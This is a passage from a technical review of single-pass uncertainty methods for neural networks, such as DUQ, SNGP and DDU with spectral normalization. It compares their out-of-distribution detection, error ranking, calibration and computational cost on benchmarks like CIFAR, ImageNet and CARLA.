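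The evidence for the lower limit is weaker than the table suggests. Venkataramanan and Denzler also tried nine other pairs of values for λ_1 and λ_2. All nine beat the network without regularization, but none beat the version that limited only the largest singular value. Raising λ_2 from 1 to 1.2 lowered the AUPR from 90.58 to 89.36, and raising λ_1 from 0.1 to 0.4 lowered it to 88.43. Postels and colleagues likewise found that stronger regularization can make uncertainty scores worse. The spread is also hard to interpret because it is given as ± 0.01 next to scores out of 100. If it is a fraction, it equals one point, which is more than the lower limit gained.

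The lower limit is also a weak guarantee. With λ_1 = 0.1, ten layers in a row can still shrink a distance by a factor of ten billion. A layer that reduces the dimension can also discard information without penalty. In the toy problem with a relevant input x_1 and an irrelevant input x_2, the weight matrix (1, 0) outputs x_1 and drops x_2, so it maps the inputs (1, 0) and (1, 1000) to the same point. This matrix still satisfies both limits, because Venkataramanan and Denzler compute the singular values from the smaller of WWᵀ and WᵀW, which here is the number 1.

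### Tightening the class clusters

Another kind of test deliberately makes collapse worse. In *Don't Collapse Your Features*, Ray (2026) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with CenterLoss, an extra training term that pulls the features of each training image towards the centre of its class. Ray expected the tighter clusters to help with OOD detection. The detector was a small network that combined the Mahalanobis distance to the class centres with two other scores. Ray trained it partly on SVHN images and noise, and tested it on different SVHN images, 50 classes from CIFAR-100 and new noise images.

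| Version | Accuracy | SVHN | CIFAR-100 classes | Noise | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With CenterLoss | 93.4% | 0.916 | 0.896 | 0.998 | 0.937 |
| Without CenterLoss | 93.1% | 0.937 | 0.908 | 1.000 | 0.948 |

CenterLoss made the clusters much tighter, tripling the ratio of between-class to within-class distance from 2.5 to 7.5. It also raised accuracy slightly but lowered the average AUROC by 0.012.

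The comparison uses a single training run of each version. Five runs with CenterLoss gave averages from 0.921 to 0.945, with a standard deviation of 0.0085, so a gap of 0.012 could be partly due to chance. Ray didn't repeat the version without CenterLoss. The SVHN training images don't seem to explain the result, because training the small network on noise alone only changed the average from 0.9366 to 0.9377.

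Tight clusters don't necessarily make OOD detection harder. Suppose an OOD input's features lie 4 units from the nearest class centre, and that class has a standard deviation of 1. If CenterLoss halves the standard deviation without moving the OOD input, the distance grows from 4 to 8 standard deviations and detection gets easier. If it also pulls the OOD input to 1.5 units from the centre, the distance falls to 3 standard deviations and detection gets harder. Ray offers two other explanations, that tight clusters may leave less room to separate OOD inputs and that they may make the covariance matrix hard to estimate. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these possibilities.

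Ray's result is consistent with that of DUQ, which did worse than a softmax network on CIFAR-10 when trained without its gradient penalty. Both results support the diagnosis that squeezing a class together can harm detection, but Ray's study doesn't test spectral normalization as a remedy, since none of its networks used it.

The best version in Ray's study had no distance constraint beyond the ResNet's ordinary shortcuts. On the CIFAR-100 classes, which were not used to train the detector, it reached an AUROC of 0.908, compared with 0.878 for an ensemble of five networks.

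## Uncertainty scores under gradual distribution shift

An OOD test mixes two datasets and checks whether a score can separate them. In practice, inputs often change more gradually. Evening falls or a lens gets dirty, but the classes stay the same and the network still classifies many inputs correctly. Users then need to know which predictions are wrong, and a score that detects the change may not identify those errors.

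### Detecting a change and predicting errors

Suppose a classifier of road signs receives 1,000 photographs taken by day and 1,000 taken at dusk, and its uncertainty score is the darkness of the photograph. The score separates dusk from day with an AUROC of 1. If the classifier is 90% accurate in both conditions and its errors are unrelated to darkness within each, a wrong prediction gets a higher score than a correct one only half the time, so the AUROC for detecting errors is 0.5. If accuracy at dusk drops to 60%, that AUROC rises to 0.70, because 80% of the errors but only 40% of the correct predictions now come from dusk. Among the dusk photographs, the score still doesn't separate wrong predictions from correct ones.

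Postels and colleagues point out that a method can detect OOD inputs without information about the classifier, but needs that information to predict the classifier's errors.

The main test of DDU on gradual shift measures how well feature density distinguishes corrupted images from clean ones. Mukhoti and colleagues used CIFAR-10-C, which contains the CIFAR-10 test images with 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise and motion blur, each at five levels of severity. They plotted the AUROC at each severity, averaged over the kinds of corruption, for four network architectures. The averages lie roughly between 0.6 and 0.9, and DDU beat softmax entropy and SNGP on all four architectures.

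This AUROC counts every corrupted image as one the score should flag, even if the network classifies it correctly. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, a plain Wide ResNet classified 79% of corrupted CIFAR-10 images correctly, so a perfect detector of corruption would flag nearly four correct predictions for every wrong one.

### Measuring how well a score ranks errors

Postels and colleagues (2022) tested whether the scores predict errors. They trained DUQ, SNGP and DDU, along with three methods that preserve information without a distance constraint. MIR adds a decoder that reconstructs the input, DCU uses contrastive pre-training, and PostNet trains a normalizing flow for each class together with the network. MIR, DCU and DDU score inputs by a density fitted to the features. Postels and colleagues left out DUE because they expected it to add little to the SNGP results.

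The baselines were softmax entropy, a deep ensemble and Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random units in each of several passes through one network and averages the predictions.

ECE was unsuitable because it requires probabilities, and most of the single-pass methods output a distance or density instead. Postels and colleagues used two measures that depend only on how a score orders the predictions. One is the AUROC for separating wrong predictions from correct ones. The other is the relative area under the lift curve (rAULC), which they compute as follows:

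1. Sort the predictions from least to most uncertain.
2. For each fraction q of the list, divide the accuracy of the q most certain predictions by the overall accuracy.
3. Average these ratios and subtract 1, so that a random order scores about 0.
4. Divide by the result for a perfect order, which puts every wrong prediction last.

For four predictions, one of them wrong, the two measures give:

| Rank of the wrong prediction | AUROC | rAULC |
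|---|---|---|
| Most uncertain | 1 | 1 |
| Second most uncertain | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Third most uncertain | 0.33 | −0.11 |
| Least uncertain | 0 | −1.44 |

Postels and colleagues call this property calibration, but it is weaker than calibration as measured by expected calibration error (ECE). A score can rank predictions perfectly without its values indicating how often the model is right.

### Corrupted photographs

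All methods used a ResNet-50. The table gives accuracy on clean test images, and the two measures on clean and corrupted images together, averaged over the kinds of corruption and five training runs.

| Method | CIFAR-10 accuracy | AUROC | rAULC | CIFAR-100 accuracy | AUROC | rAULC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 88.2% | 0.782 | 0.708 | 61.0% | 0.762 | 0.596 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 88.5% | 0.866 | 0.829 | 61.5% | 0.818 | 0.726 |
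| Ensemble | 91.0% | 0.850 | 0.833 | 62.8% | 0.824 | 0.713 |
| SNGP | 90.3% | 0.833 | 0.766 | 61.1% | 0.788 | 0.623 |
| DUQ | 86.0% | 0.773 | 0.614 | did not converge | – | – |
| DDU | 88.4% | 0.673 | 0.441 | 60.9% | 0.635 | 0.339 |
| MIR | 88.9% | 0.790 | 0.697 | 61.7% | 0.726 | 0.514 |
| DCU | 94.5% | 0.794 | 0.706 | 64.2% | 0.750 | 0.558 |
| PostNet | 88.2% | 0.784 | 0.676 | 52.0% | 0.743 | 0.603 |

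Dropout and the ensemble ranked errors best. SNGP was the only single-pass method that beat softmax entropy on every measure, and DDU was the worst on all of them.

DDU's result probably overstates its weakness. Postels and colleagues also tested OOD detection with the CIFAR-10 networks, and their DDU reached an AUROC of only 0.663 against SVHN, compared with the 0.948 that Mukhoti and colleagues had reported with the same architecture. This poor detection does not fit Postels and colleagues' general conclusion that single-pass methods detect OOD inputs well but rank errors badly. SNGP fits it better, since it ranked errors less well than the ensemble but beat it at detecting CIFAR-100 images (0.861 compared with 0.758) and nearly matched it on SVHN (0.925 compared with 0.937).

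### Street scenes

Postels and colleagues then moved to semantic segmentation, which classifies every pixel separately. They extended SNGP by applying the same Gaussian process layer at every location. For DDU and MIR, they fitted 20 Gaussians, one per class, to the features of individual locations and interpolated the scores to full resolution. DUQ did not converge. They did not scale up DCU, which needs very large batches, or PostNet, which becomes unstable with more than ten feature dimensions.

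One test applied the same 15 corruptions to Cityscapes, a set of photographs of city streets, and the other used CARLA, a driving simulator. In CARLA, the researchers recorded 32 sequences of 500 frames in each of four towns. The training data had the sun overhead. For the test, they lowered the sun step by step to 5 degrees below the horizon and increased the rain in four steps.

The table gives the mean intersection over union (mIoU) on unshifted images, which is the overlap between the predicted and true regions divided by their combined area, averaged over classes. The other columns show how well each score ranked misclassified pixels.

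| Method | Cityscapes mIoU | AUROC | rAULC | CARLA mIoU | AUROC | rAULC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.503 | 0.815 | 0.737 | 0.422 | 0.854 | 0.818 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.506 | 0.846 | 0.785 | 0.410 | 0.843 | 0.730 |
| Ensemble | 0.525 | 0.835 | 0.751 | 0.428 | 0.863 | 0.812 |
| SNGP | 0.519 | 0.833 | 0.759 | 0.424 | 0.853 | 0.813 |
| DDU | 0.505 | 0.731 | 0.542 | 0.408 | 0.467 | −0.038 |
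| MIR | 0.504 | 0.729 | 0.564 | 0.412 | 0.744 | 0.619 |

The methods rank similarly on Cityscapes and CIFAR. The paper states that SNGP also consistently beat softmax entropy on CARLA, but SNGP is slightly behind in its reported results, with an AUROC of 0.853 against 0.854 and an rAULC of 0.813 against 0.818. Softmax entropy had the highest rAULC of any method on CARLA, so the results under this more realistic shift give no reason to replace it with a single-pass alternative.

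DDU's AUROC of 0.467 on CARLA means wrong pixels tended to have slightly higher densities than correct ones. This can happen if a change in lighting moves easy pixels the furthest from the training data. For example, the sky at dusk may look very different from the sky at noon, but the network can still label it correctly, whereas it may confuse a distant cyclist with a pedestrian at any time of day.

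Mukhoti and colleagues found the opposite on Pascal VOC, where DDU's density was the best guide to which pixels the network labelled wrongly. Those validation images had no added shift, so low density may mostly have marked unfamiliar objects that the network also mislabelled. A shift that affects the whole scene breaks this link between density and errors.

### Why a density score misses errors

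Postels and colleagues argue that features contain much information that is irrelevant to whether a prediction is correct. A density score responds to all of it. In the one-dimensional example used to explain DDU, the density is the same at 0 and 3.62, but the classifier is wrong half the time at 0 and only about once in two million cases at 3.62. Softmax entropy, unlike density, can rank these two inputs by their chance of error.

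Another suggested explanation is that density scores do badly because they treat the network's weights as fixed and so ignore uncertainty about them. This can't be the main reason, since softmax entropy also comes from one network with fixed weights, yet ranked errors better than DDU in every test.

SNGP avoids the problem because its score depends on the predicted logits. Suppose a two-class model is given a clear road sign at dusk, with a mean logit of 6 and a variance of 1, and a half-hidden sign at noon, with a mean logit of 0.5 and a variance of 0.1. SNGP divides each logit by a factor that grows with the variance, which gives confidences of 0.994 and 0.62. It therefore ranks the half-hidden sign as more uncertain, and the model is also more likely to misclassify that sign. A raw distance score would rank the sign at dusk as more uncertain. Postels and colleagues scored SNGP with the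 Dempster–Shafer formula instead of the confidence, but that formula also uses the logits and gives the same order if the other class has a logit of 0.

The same property makes detection worse. If the input with a logit of 6 were an OOD image instead of a sign, SNGP would still assign its prediction 99.4% confidence, whereas a distance score would flag it.

### Calibration error on corrupted images

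SNGP outputs probabilities, so Liu and colleagues could measure its ECE. The table gives the ECE on corrupted images, averaged over ten runs, for a Wide ResNet-28-10 on the CIFAR datasets and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.153 | 0.258 | 0.103 |
| Spectral normalization only | 0.150 | 0.268 | 0.074 |
| Gaussian process layer only | 0.100 | 0.059 | 0.049 |
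| Gaussian process layer and gradient penalty | 0.149 | 0.269 | not tested |
| SNGP | 0.099 | 0.060 | 0.045 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.099 | 0.136 | 0.046 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.092 | 0.146 | 0.047 |
| Ensemble of ten SNGP networks | 0.042 | 0.064 | 0.050 |

On corrupted CIFAR-100, SNGP's ECE was less than a quarter of the plain network's and less than half the ensemble's. The Gaussian process layer alone did just as well, so it accounts for all of this gain. Spectral normalization alone made ECE slightly worse on corrupted CIFAR-100, though it helped on ImageNet. Adding DUQ's gradient penalty to the Gaussian process layer eliminated the gain.

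SNGP was hardly more accurate than the plain network on these images (55.3% compared with 55.0%), so its better calibration came from being less confident. If each network's calibration error came entirely from overconfidence, the plain network's average confidence was about 81% and SNGP's about 61%.

This may not be an effect of distance. The Gaussian process layer also lowered ECE on clean CIFAR-100 images, from 0.107 to 0.034, so it may reduce confidence everywhere, as temperature scaling does. Liu and colleagues could have tested this with a temperature-scaled plain network, but they did not include one. Their dropout results support the same explanation. Adding dropout to SNGP on CIFAR-100 raised ECE from 0.030 to 0.128 on clean images and from 0.060 to 0.116 on corrupted ones, probably because the two methods each lower confidence and together made the model underconfident.

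A uniform reduction in confidence improves ECE but barely changes the order of the predictions, and with two classes it doesn't change the order at all. This may be why SNGP's advantage on corrupted CIFAR-100 looks so much smaller in the tests by Postels and colleagues, where its AUROC for detecting errors was 0.788, against 0.762 for softmax entropy.

Dawood, Ruijsink and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Deep Learning Model Calibration for Cardiac Applications using Deterministic Uncertainty Networks*, reported better results for spectral normalization in medical imaging. They trained a three-dimensional ResNet-50 to detect artefacts in heart scans and to classify patients as healthy or as having one of four heart diseases. Their version of DDU applied spectral normalization to the fully connected layers and used softmax confidence, without feature density. The table gives balanced accuracy,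 which weights all classes equally, and ECE.

| Model | Artefacts: accuracy | Artefacts: ECE | Diagnosis: accuracy | Diagnosis: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 65% | 0.31 | 74% | 0.18 |
| Spectral normalization ("DDU") | 73% | 0.23 | 76% | 0.13 |
| Latent Discriminant deterministic Uncertainty | 72% | 0.14 | 75% | 0.12 |
| Ensemble of ten | 69% | 0.20 | 80% | 0.15 |

The test sets were small, with about 90 scans for artefacts and 100 volumes from 50 patients for diagnosis. Dawood and colleagues also tuned the learning rate and training length separately for each method, so spectral normalization may not explain all of the improvement. They tested only on data from the same sources as the training data, and they note that calibration is known to worsen when the source changes.

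### Does a stronger constraint give a better score?

On rotated MNIST digits, DUQ ranked errors worse as its penalty grew. If preserving distances makes uncertainty reliable, a stronger constraint should improve the ranking, at least until accuracy suffers. The experiment also covered DDU, SNGP and MIR, and the table gives the correlation between each method's regularization strength and its rAULC.

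| Method | Linear correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| DUQ | −0.83 | −0.83 |
| DDU | −0.30 | −0.43 |
| SNGP | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| MIR | 0.76 | 0.96 |

Only MIR, which has no distance constraint, showed a clear positive relationship. The distance-based methods showed no consistent benefit in OOD detection either. Postels and colleagues suspect the reason is that Euclidean distance between images means little in so many dimensions.

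This is a weak test of SNGP and DDU. Postels and colleagues say that spectral normalization requires residual layers, but they describe the networks in this test as plain stacks of layers, where it does not prevent collapse. Rotation is also an awkward shift for digits, because a 6 turned upside down looks like a normal 9. The network will misread it, and no score based on the image can be expected to detect the error.

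### Later comparisons on ImageNet

In 2024, Mucsányi and colleagues compared 18 methods on ImageNet by fine-tuning a pre-trained ResNet-50. The methods included SNGP, DDU and the Mahalanobis detector. DUQ had memory and stability problems and appears only in their CIFAR-10 results. On clean images, most methods had an AUROC for detecting errors within 0.014 of the plain network's.

Each model also abstained on its most uncertain inputs, and its accuracy on the rest was averaged over all abstention rates. Every method except the Mahalanobis detector scored above 0.91, compared with an accuracy of about 0.785 without abstention, but only a few beat the plain network. DDU may have scored this high because its softmax output can rank errors even if its density cannot.

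At the highest severity of corruption on ImageNet, accuracy fell below 25%, but the AUROC for detecting errors stayed almost constant for every method except the Mahalanobis detector. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC fell along with accuracy. The ranking of the methods also differed substantially between the two datasets on nine of 13 tasks, so the results of Postels and colleagues on CIFAR may not predict how the methods compare on larger datasets.

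DDU's lead in detecting corruption did not carry over to ImageNet, where it had the lowest AUROC of the 18 methods (0.675) at telling moderately corrupted images from clean ones. The Mahalanobis detector had the highest AUROC, but it had been trained on corruptions of exactly that severity, and its advantage disappeared at the next severity level.

Mucsányi and colleagues found support for DDU's idea of keeping two scores. The Mahalanobis score had a rank correlation of only 0.15 with the plain network's uncertainty, so the two carry different information. For SNGP and the other methods that output a distribution over class probabilities, the standard formula for splitting uncertainty gave aleatoric and epistemic scores with a rank correlation of at least 0.78.

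In 2026, Hofman and colleagues ran a similar abstention test on clean ImageNet images and again found the plain network highly competitive. They attribute the better results of some methods mainly to how those methods build their ensembles.

Their active learning experiments also suggest that a score tied to the prediction is often more useful than a purely epistemic one. On CIFAR-10, choosing images by total uncertainty worked at least as well as choosing by epistemic uncertainty. The best strategy was to label the images with the smallest gap between the two highest class probabilities. DUQ, which uses a single network, came close to the ensembles in this test.

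## Cost in accuracy, training time and scale

Single-pass methods avoid running several networks for each prediction, but constraining the feature extractor adds work to every training step and restricts what the network can learn. The uncertainty score also needs memory and computation that grow with the number of classes and features, which has caused most of the problems on large tasks.

### Training time

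DUQ's constraint slows training considerably. Van Amersfoort and colleagues timed one epoch, a single pass through the training set, on an Nvidia 1080 Ti graphics card.

| Model | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|
| Softmax network | 21 |
| DUQ without the gradient penalty | 27 |
| DUQ with the gradient penalty | 103 |
| Ensemble of five softmax networks | 105 |

DUQ's output layer added 6 seconds and the gradient penalty another 76. To compute the penalty, each training step runs the network forwards and backwards to find how the kernel values change with the pixels, then differentiates that calculation again with respect to the weights.

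Training DUQ took about as long as training five softmax networks. An ensemble of three softmax networks, which would have taken 63 seconds per epoch to train, reached an AUROC of 0.926 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, compared with DUQ's 0.927. DUQ saves time only at prediction, when it no longer needs the gradient penalty. Its predictions are then 25% slower than one softmax network's and about four times as fast as those of an ensemble of five.

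Spectral normalization requires far less computation. In the last stage of a Wide ResNet-28-10, a 3 × 3 convolution from 640 channels to 640 has about 3.7 million weights. One round of power iteration uses each weight twice, for about 7.4 million multiplications. The convolution applies every weight at 64 positions in each image, so a batch of 128 images takes 30 billion multiplications in the forward pass alone, about 4,000 times as many. Liu and colleagues underestimate the computation for power iteration by putting it at the sum of the layers' widths, since each round multiplies the whole weight matrix by a vector, but the true amount is still negligible.

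SNGP's output layer also adds little computation. With 640 features and 1,024 random cosines, it needs about 0.7 million multiplications per image to compute the cosines and 1 million for the variance, compared with 236 million for the single convolution above.

Computing DDU's score adds little to prediction time when there are few classes. Mukhoti and colleagues measured the time for one prediction in their segmentation experiment on Pascal VOC, which has 21 classes including the background.

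| Method | Milliseconds per prediction | Mean intersection over union |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax network | 275 | 78.53 |
| DDU | 264 | 78.53 |
| Ensemble of three | 876 | 78.47 |
| Dropout with five passes | 1,577 | 78.61 |

DDU can't really be faster than the softmax network, since it does the same work and then computes a density. The 11 milliseconds probably reflect differences in code or measurement. The identical overlap scores suggest that both rows use the same trained network. If so, DDU's good results on this task came from fitting a density to an existing network, without retraining it under a constraint.

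### Accuracy

Liu and colleagues reported the accuracy of SNGP and of each of its parts on five tasks. The ensemble column shows how much accuracy a user loses by choosing a single network.

| Task | Plain network | Spectral normalization only | Gaussian process layer only | SNGP | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.8% | 96.0% | 95.8% | 95.7% | 96.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.4% | 80.5% | 80.3% | 80.3% | 82.5% |
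| ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.4% | 76.0% | 76.1% | 77.9% |
| Chatbot requests (CLINC) | 96.5% | 95.4% | 95.9% | 96.6% | 97.5% |
| Bacterial sequences | 84.4% | 85.6% | 85.2% | 85.7% | 87.2% |

On ImageNet, SNGP was 0.1 points less accurate than the plain network, but its ECE was lower (0.013 compared with 0.032). On corrupted ImageNet images, it was more accurate than the plain network (41.1% compared with 40.5%). The ensemble was 0.7 to 2.2 points more accurate than SNGP on every task. An ensemble of ten SNGP networks reached 78.1% accuracy on ImageNet, but its ECE was 0.039, three times that of a single SNGP network.

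Spectral normalization did not reduce accuracy on the image tasks because the limit on the spectral norm was loose, at c = 6. With c = 0.9, Smith and colleagues' networks were one percentage point less accurate on CIFAR-10.

In a block h(x) = x + g(x), a tight limit on how much g can stretch distances reduces accuracy because it pushes the block towards the identity, the function that returns its input unchanged. If g stretches distances by at most 0.1, moving the input by 10 changes g(x) by at most 1, so the output moves by nearly the same vector as the input. At a limit of 0, g is constant and the block only shifts its input.

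A limit below 1 also rules out some simple classifiers. Suppose the inputs are single numbers and the network must separate 0 from both −1 and 1. Each residual block x + g(x) is then strictly increasing, because g can never fall as fast as x rises. The three points therefore stay in order through any number of blocks, and no threshold on the output can separate 0 from the other two. A layer that first maps the input to more dimensions, for example to (x, |x|), solves the problem.

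The gradient penalty reduces accuracy more on harder tasks. DUQ lost about a point on CIFAR-10, but its output layer also differs from softmax, so the penalty may not explain the whole loss. Liu and colleagues' version with a Gaussian process layer isolates the penalty's effect better. It matched the unpenalized version's accuracy on CIFAR-10 (95.8%) but was 0.6 points lower on CIFAR-100 (79.7% compared with 80.3%). Liu and colleagues also report that the penalty can make training deep residual networks unstable.

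The output layer can reduce accuracy more than spectral normalization does. When Mukhoti and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, the plain network reached 77.9% accuracy, SNGP 74.7% and DDU 79.3%. SNGP and DDU both use spectral normalization, so it can't explain SNGP's 3.2-point loss. The cause must be the Gaussian process layer or the training recipe, which followed the original SNGP paper. Liu and colleagues saw no such loss with a Wide ResNet, so the recipe may not suit a ResNet-50.

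### Many classes

Neither Mukhoti and colleagues nor Postels and colleagues got DUQ to converge on CIFAR-100. Mukhoti and colleagues attribute this to its loss, which treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. With 100 classes, each image is a positive example for one question and a negative example for the other 99.

DUQ also becomes very large when there are many classes, because each class needs its own weight matrix. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, so with centroids of the same length, each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes would need a 2,048 by 2,048 matrix. That is 4.2 billion trainable weights, compared with about 25 million in the rest of the network. Centroids of length 256 would still require over 500 million.

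Liu and colleagues left DUQ and IsoMax out of their ImageNet results because both were difficult to scale and tended to be less accurate than a plain network. IsoMax replaces the usual softmax scores with distances to a learned prototype of each class. An improved version, IsoMax+, reached 77.3% accuracy on CIFAR-100, compared with 80.4% for the plain network.

DDU has no trainable output layer beyond softmax, so it has no such convergence problem. But it needs a covariance matrix for each class, and for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet the memory is

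1,000 × 2,048 × 2,048 × 4 bytes ≈ 17 GB

in single precision, in which each number takes four bytes. The network's own weights take about 0.1 GB. Computing all 1,000 densities for one image takes about 4 billion multiplications, roughly as many as the network needs to process the image. Since a covariance matrix is symmetric, storing a triangular factor of it halves both figures. For CIFAR-10 and a Wide ResNet with 640 features, the ten matrices take only 16 MB.

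Mukhoti and colleagues ran DDU on ImageNet, and Mucsányi and colleagues later did too. Liu and colleagues describe both DDU and DUE as computationally prohibitive for tasks like ImageNet, which is too strong for DDU.

### Singular covariance matrices

A more fundamental problem is that each class has too few images. A covariance matrix estimated from n images has rank at most n − 1, meaning that the images vary in at most n − 1 independent directions. ImageNet has at most 1,300 training images per class, so at least 749 of the 2,048 directions have an estimated variance of zero. On CIFAR-100, with 500 images per class and 640 features, at least 141 do. The matrix is then singular, and the Gaussian density is undefined because it divides by the variance in each direction.

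Statisticians have several standard remedies:

- **Adding a small constant ε to every variance.** The matrix becomes invertible, but the density then depends heavily on ε. Suppose a feature vector lies 0.1 outside the directions in which its class varies. This lowers the log density by 0.1²/(2ε), which is 50 for ε = 0.0001 and 0.5 for ε = 0.01.
- **Sharing one covariance matrix between all classes.** ImageNet's 1.28 million images are ample for this, and the matrix takes only 17 MB. But in most of Mukhoti and colleagues' tests, including those on ImageNet, it detected OOD inputs less well than separate matrices.
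- **Reducing the number of features.** Projecting the features onto the directions with the most variance leaves fewer variances to estimate, but discards whatever the other directions contained.

Mukhoti and colleagues' published algorithm uses the plain covariance formula without any of these corrections. But they report results with separate matrices on both CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, so their implementation must have handled the singular matrices somehow.

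With a small ε, the first remedy can give new images of a known class far lower densities than any training image. This is because every training image lies exactly within the directions in which its class's training images vary, while a new image from the same class usually lies slightly outside them. AUROC is unaffected if OOD images score lower still, but a fixed threshold can fail. Mukhoti and colleagues suggest choosing the threshold from the densities of the training images. With singular covariance matrices, this could reject most of the new images that the model should accept.

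SNGP's precision matrix P is always invertible, however few images a class has, because it starts as the identity and each training example can only add to it. In directions without training data, the variance keeps its prior value instead of falling to zero, so the uncertainty stays high there. P also takes less memory than DDU's matrices, about 4 MB if all classes share it and 4 GB if each of 1,000 classes has its own.

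### ImageNet against ImageNet-O

ImageNet-O is a set of images from outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes. It includes only images that an ordinary ResNet-50 classified with high confidence, so softmax scores should do badly on it.

Mukhoti and colleagues trained three architectures on ImageNet and used ImageNet-O as the OOD data. The 2021 preprint and the 2023 published version report different AUROCs, and the table gives both. The ensemble has three networks and is scored by mutual information.

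| Network | Softmax entropy, 2021 → 2023 | Ensemble, 2021 → 2023 | DDU, 2021 → 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.507 → 0.514 | 0.555 → 0.624 | 0.594 → 0.713 |
| Wide ResNet-50-2 | 0.504 → 0.527 | 0.580 → 0.648 | 0.632 → 0.731 |
| VGG-16 | 0.505 → 0.507 | 0.566 → 0.606 | 0.517 → 0.543 |

The classification accuracies are identical in the two versions, which suggests that the networks stayed the same and the detection test changed. In both versions, DDU beat the ensemble on the two residual networks and lost to it on the VGG-16, which has neither shortcuts nor spectral normalization.

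DDU beats softmax entropy partly because ImageNet-O consists of images chosen because softmax confidence fails on them, so almost any score that differs from softmax confidence should do better there. The comparison with the VGG-16 also doesn't isolate the effect of the constraint, since the architectures differ in other ways. Training the ResNet-50 without spectral normalization and fitting the same density would have been a better test.

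Even the higher figures are modest. At an AUROC of 0.713, the model scores the ImageNet image as less familiar than the ImageNet-O image in 29% of random pairs.

### Transformers and pre-trained networks

Practitioners now often start from a large pre-trained network, and the spectral-norm constraint is hard to add to one. Suppose a residual block's layers have a combined spectral norm of 6.7 and we scale them down to 0.9 after training. The block then computes about x + 0.13·g(x) instead of x + g(x). Later layers learned to work with the original balance between x and g(x), so the network has to train again.

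Fitting a density takes much less computation than retraining. Mukhoti and colleagues trained each ImageNet network for 90 epochs on eight graphics cards. A training step takes roughly three times as much computation as a forward pass, so retraining takes about as much computation as 270 forward passes through the dataset, while fitting the Gaussians takes one pass.

Standard attention layers are a further obstacle because they have no finite Lipschitz bound. SNGP's experiment with BERT constrained only one dense layer, so it is weak evidence about constraining a whole language model. Even that constraint, used alone, lowered accuracy on chatbot requests by 1.1 points, although the full SNGP method did not lower it.

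If a density works well on the features of any strong network, the constraint is unnecessary. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, tested how much the best OOD detection score depends on the network. They compared 22 scores on a VGG-13 trained from scratch and on a fine-tuned vision transformer. The training data were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, CIFAR-100 with 20 broad classes, and Tiny ImageNet. They grouped the OOD datasets into near, middle and far by similarity to the training data.

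The best scores differed between the two networks:

- On the VGG-13, scores computed from the logits did best on near OOD data. Scores that use the class averages or the distance to the decision boundary became more competitive as the OOD data grew less similar.
- On the vision transformer, the best scores mostly measured how much of a feature vector lies outside the main directions of the training features.

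The second result may also be relevant to DDU. When DDU's covariance matrices are singular and ε is small, its density depends mostly on how far the features lie outside the directions in which each class varies, which is similar to the quantity in that result. But DDU's density was not among the 22 scores, so the study doesn't show how well it would have done.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier trace the difference to neural collapse, a pattern that often appears late in training. The features of all training images in a class gather around a single point, and the weights of the output layer line up with these points. This differs from feature collapse, in which the features of unfamiliar inputs land among those of the training images. The VGG-13 showed strong neural collapse and the vision transformer much less. Scores based on class averages did better where neural collapse was stronger,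 so tight class clusters don't always harm detection, although Ray found a small loss from tightening them.

A predictor based on measurements of neural collapse chose scores for new networks without any OOD data for those networks. It learned from the VGG-13 networks and chose scores for ResNet-18 networks. Compared with always using the best single score, it reduced the shortfall from the ideal choice by 55% to 80%. On 47 ImageNet networks and on fine-tuned vision transformers, its choices were about as good as picking the same number of scores at random. Choosing a score for large pre-trained networks without OOD data remains unsolved.

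Normalizing the features can also help. On the ImageNet networks, Mahalanobis distance was the best of the 22 scores in 6% of comparisons when computed on the raw features and in 34% on normalized features. However, normalization rescales each feature vector to a standard length, which removes differences in length that the distance constraint is meant to make meaningful. Reducing the features to their main directions, the third remedy for singular matrices, improved Mahalanobis distance in 50 of 64 comparisons on the convolutional networks.

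None of the networks in the main experiments had spectral normalization, so the study does not directly compare constrained and unconstrained networks. In the best available comparison, which is between separate experiments, ImageNet pre-training improved detection more in Charpentier and colleagues' tests than spectral normalization did in DDU's ablations. An unconstrained network with good pre-training would therefore probably detect OOD inputs better than a constrained one trained from scratch.

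Yang and colleagues found that pre-trained features still miss most unfamiliar classes from within the training domain, but little evidence suggests that a distance constraint would fix this. Spectral normalization barely improved how well networks trained on CIFAR-10 detected CIFAR-100 images.

The constraint makes more sense when the model has to be trained from scratch because no suitable pre-trained network exists. On the bacterial sequences, spectral normalization alone raised accuracy by 1.2 points and AUROC by 0.018 with almost no extra computation. That network had no shortcut connections, so the gain probably came from ordinary regularization rather than from preserving distances.
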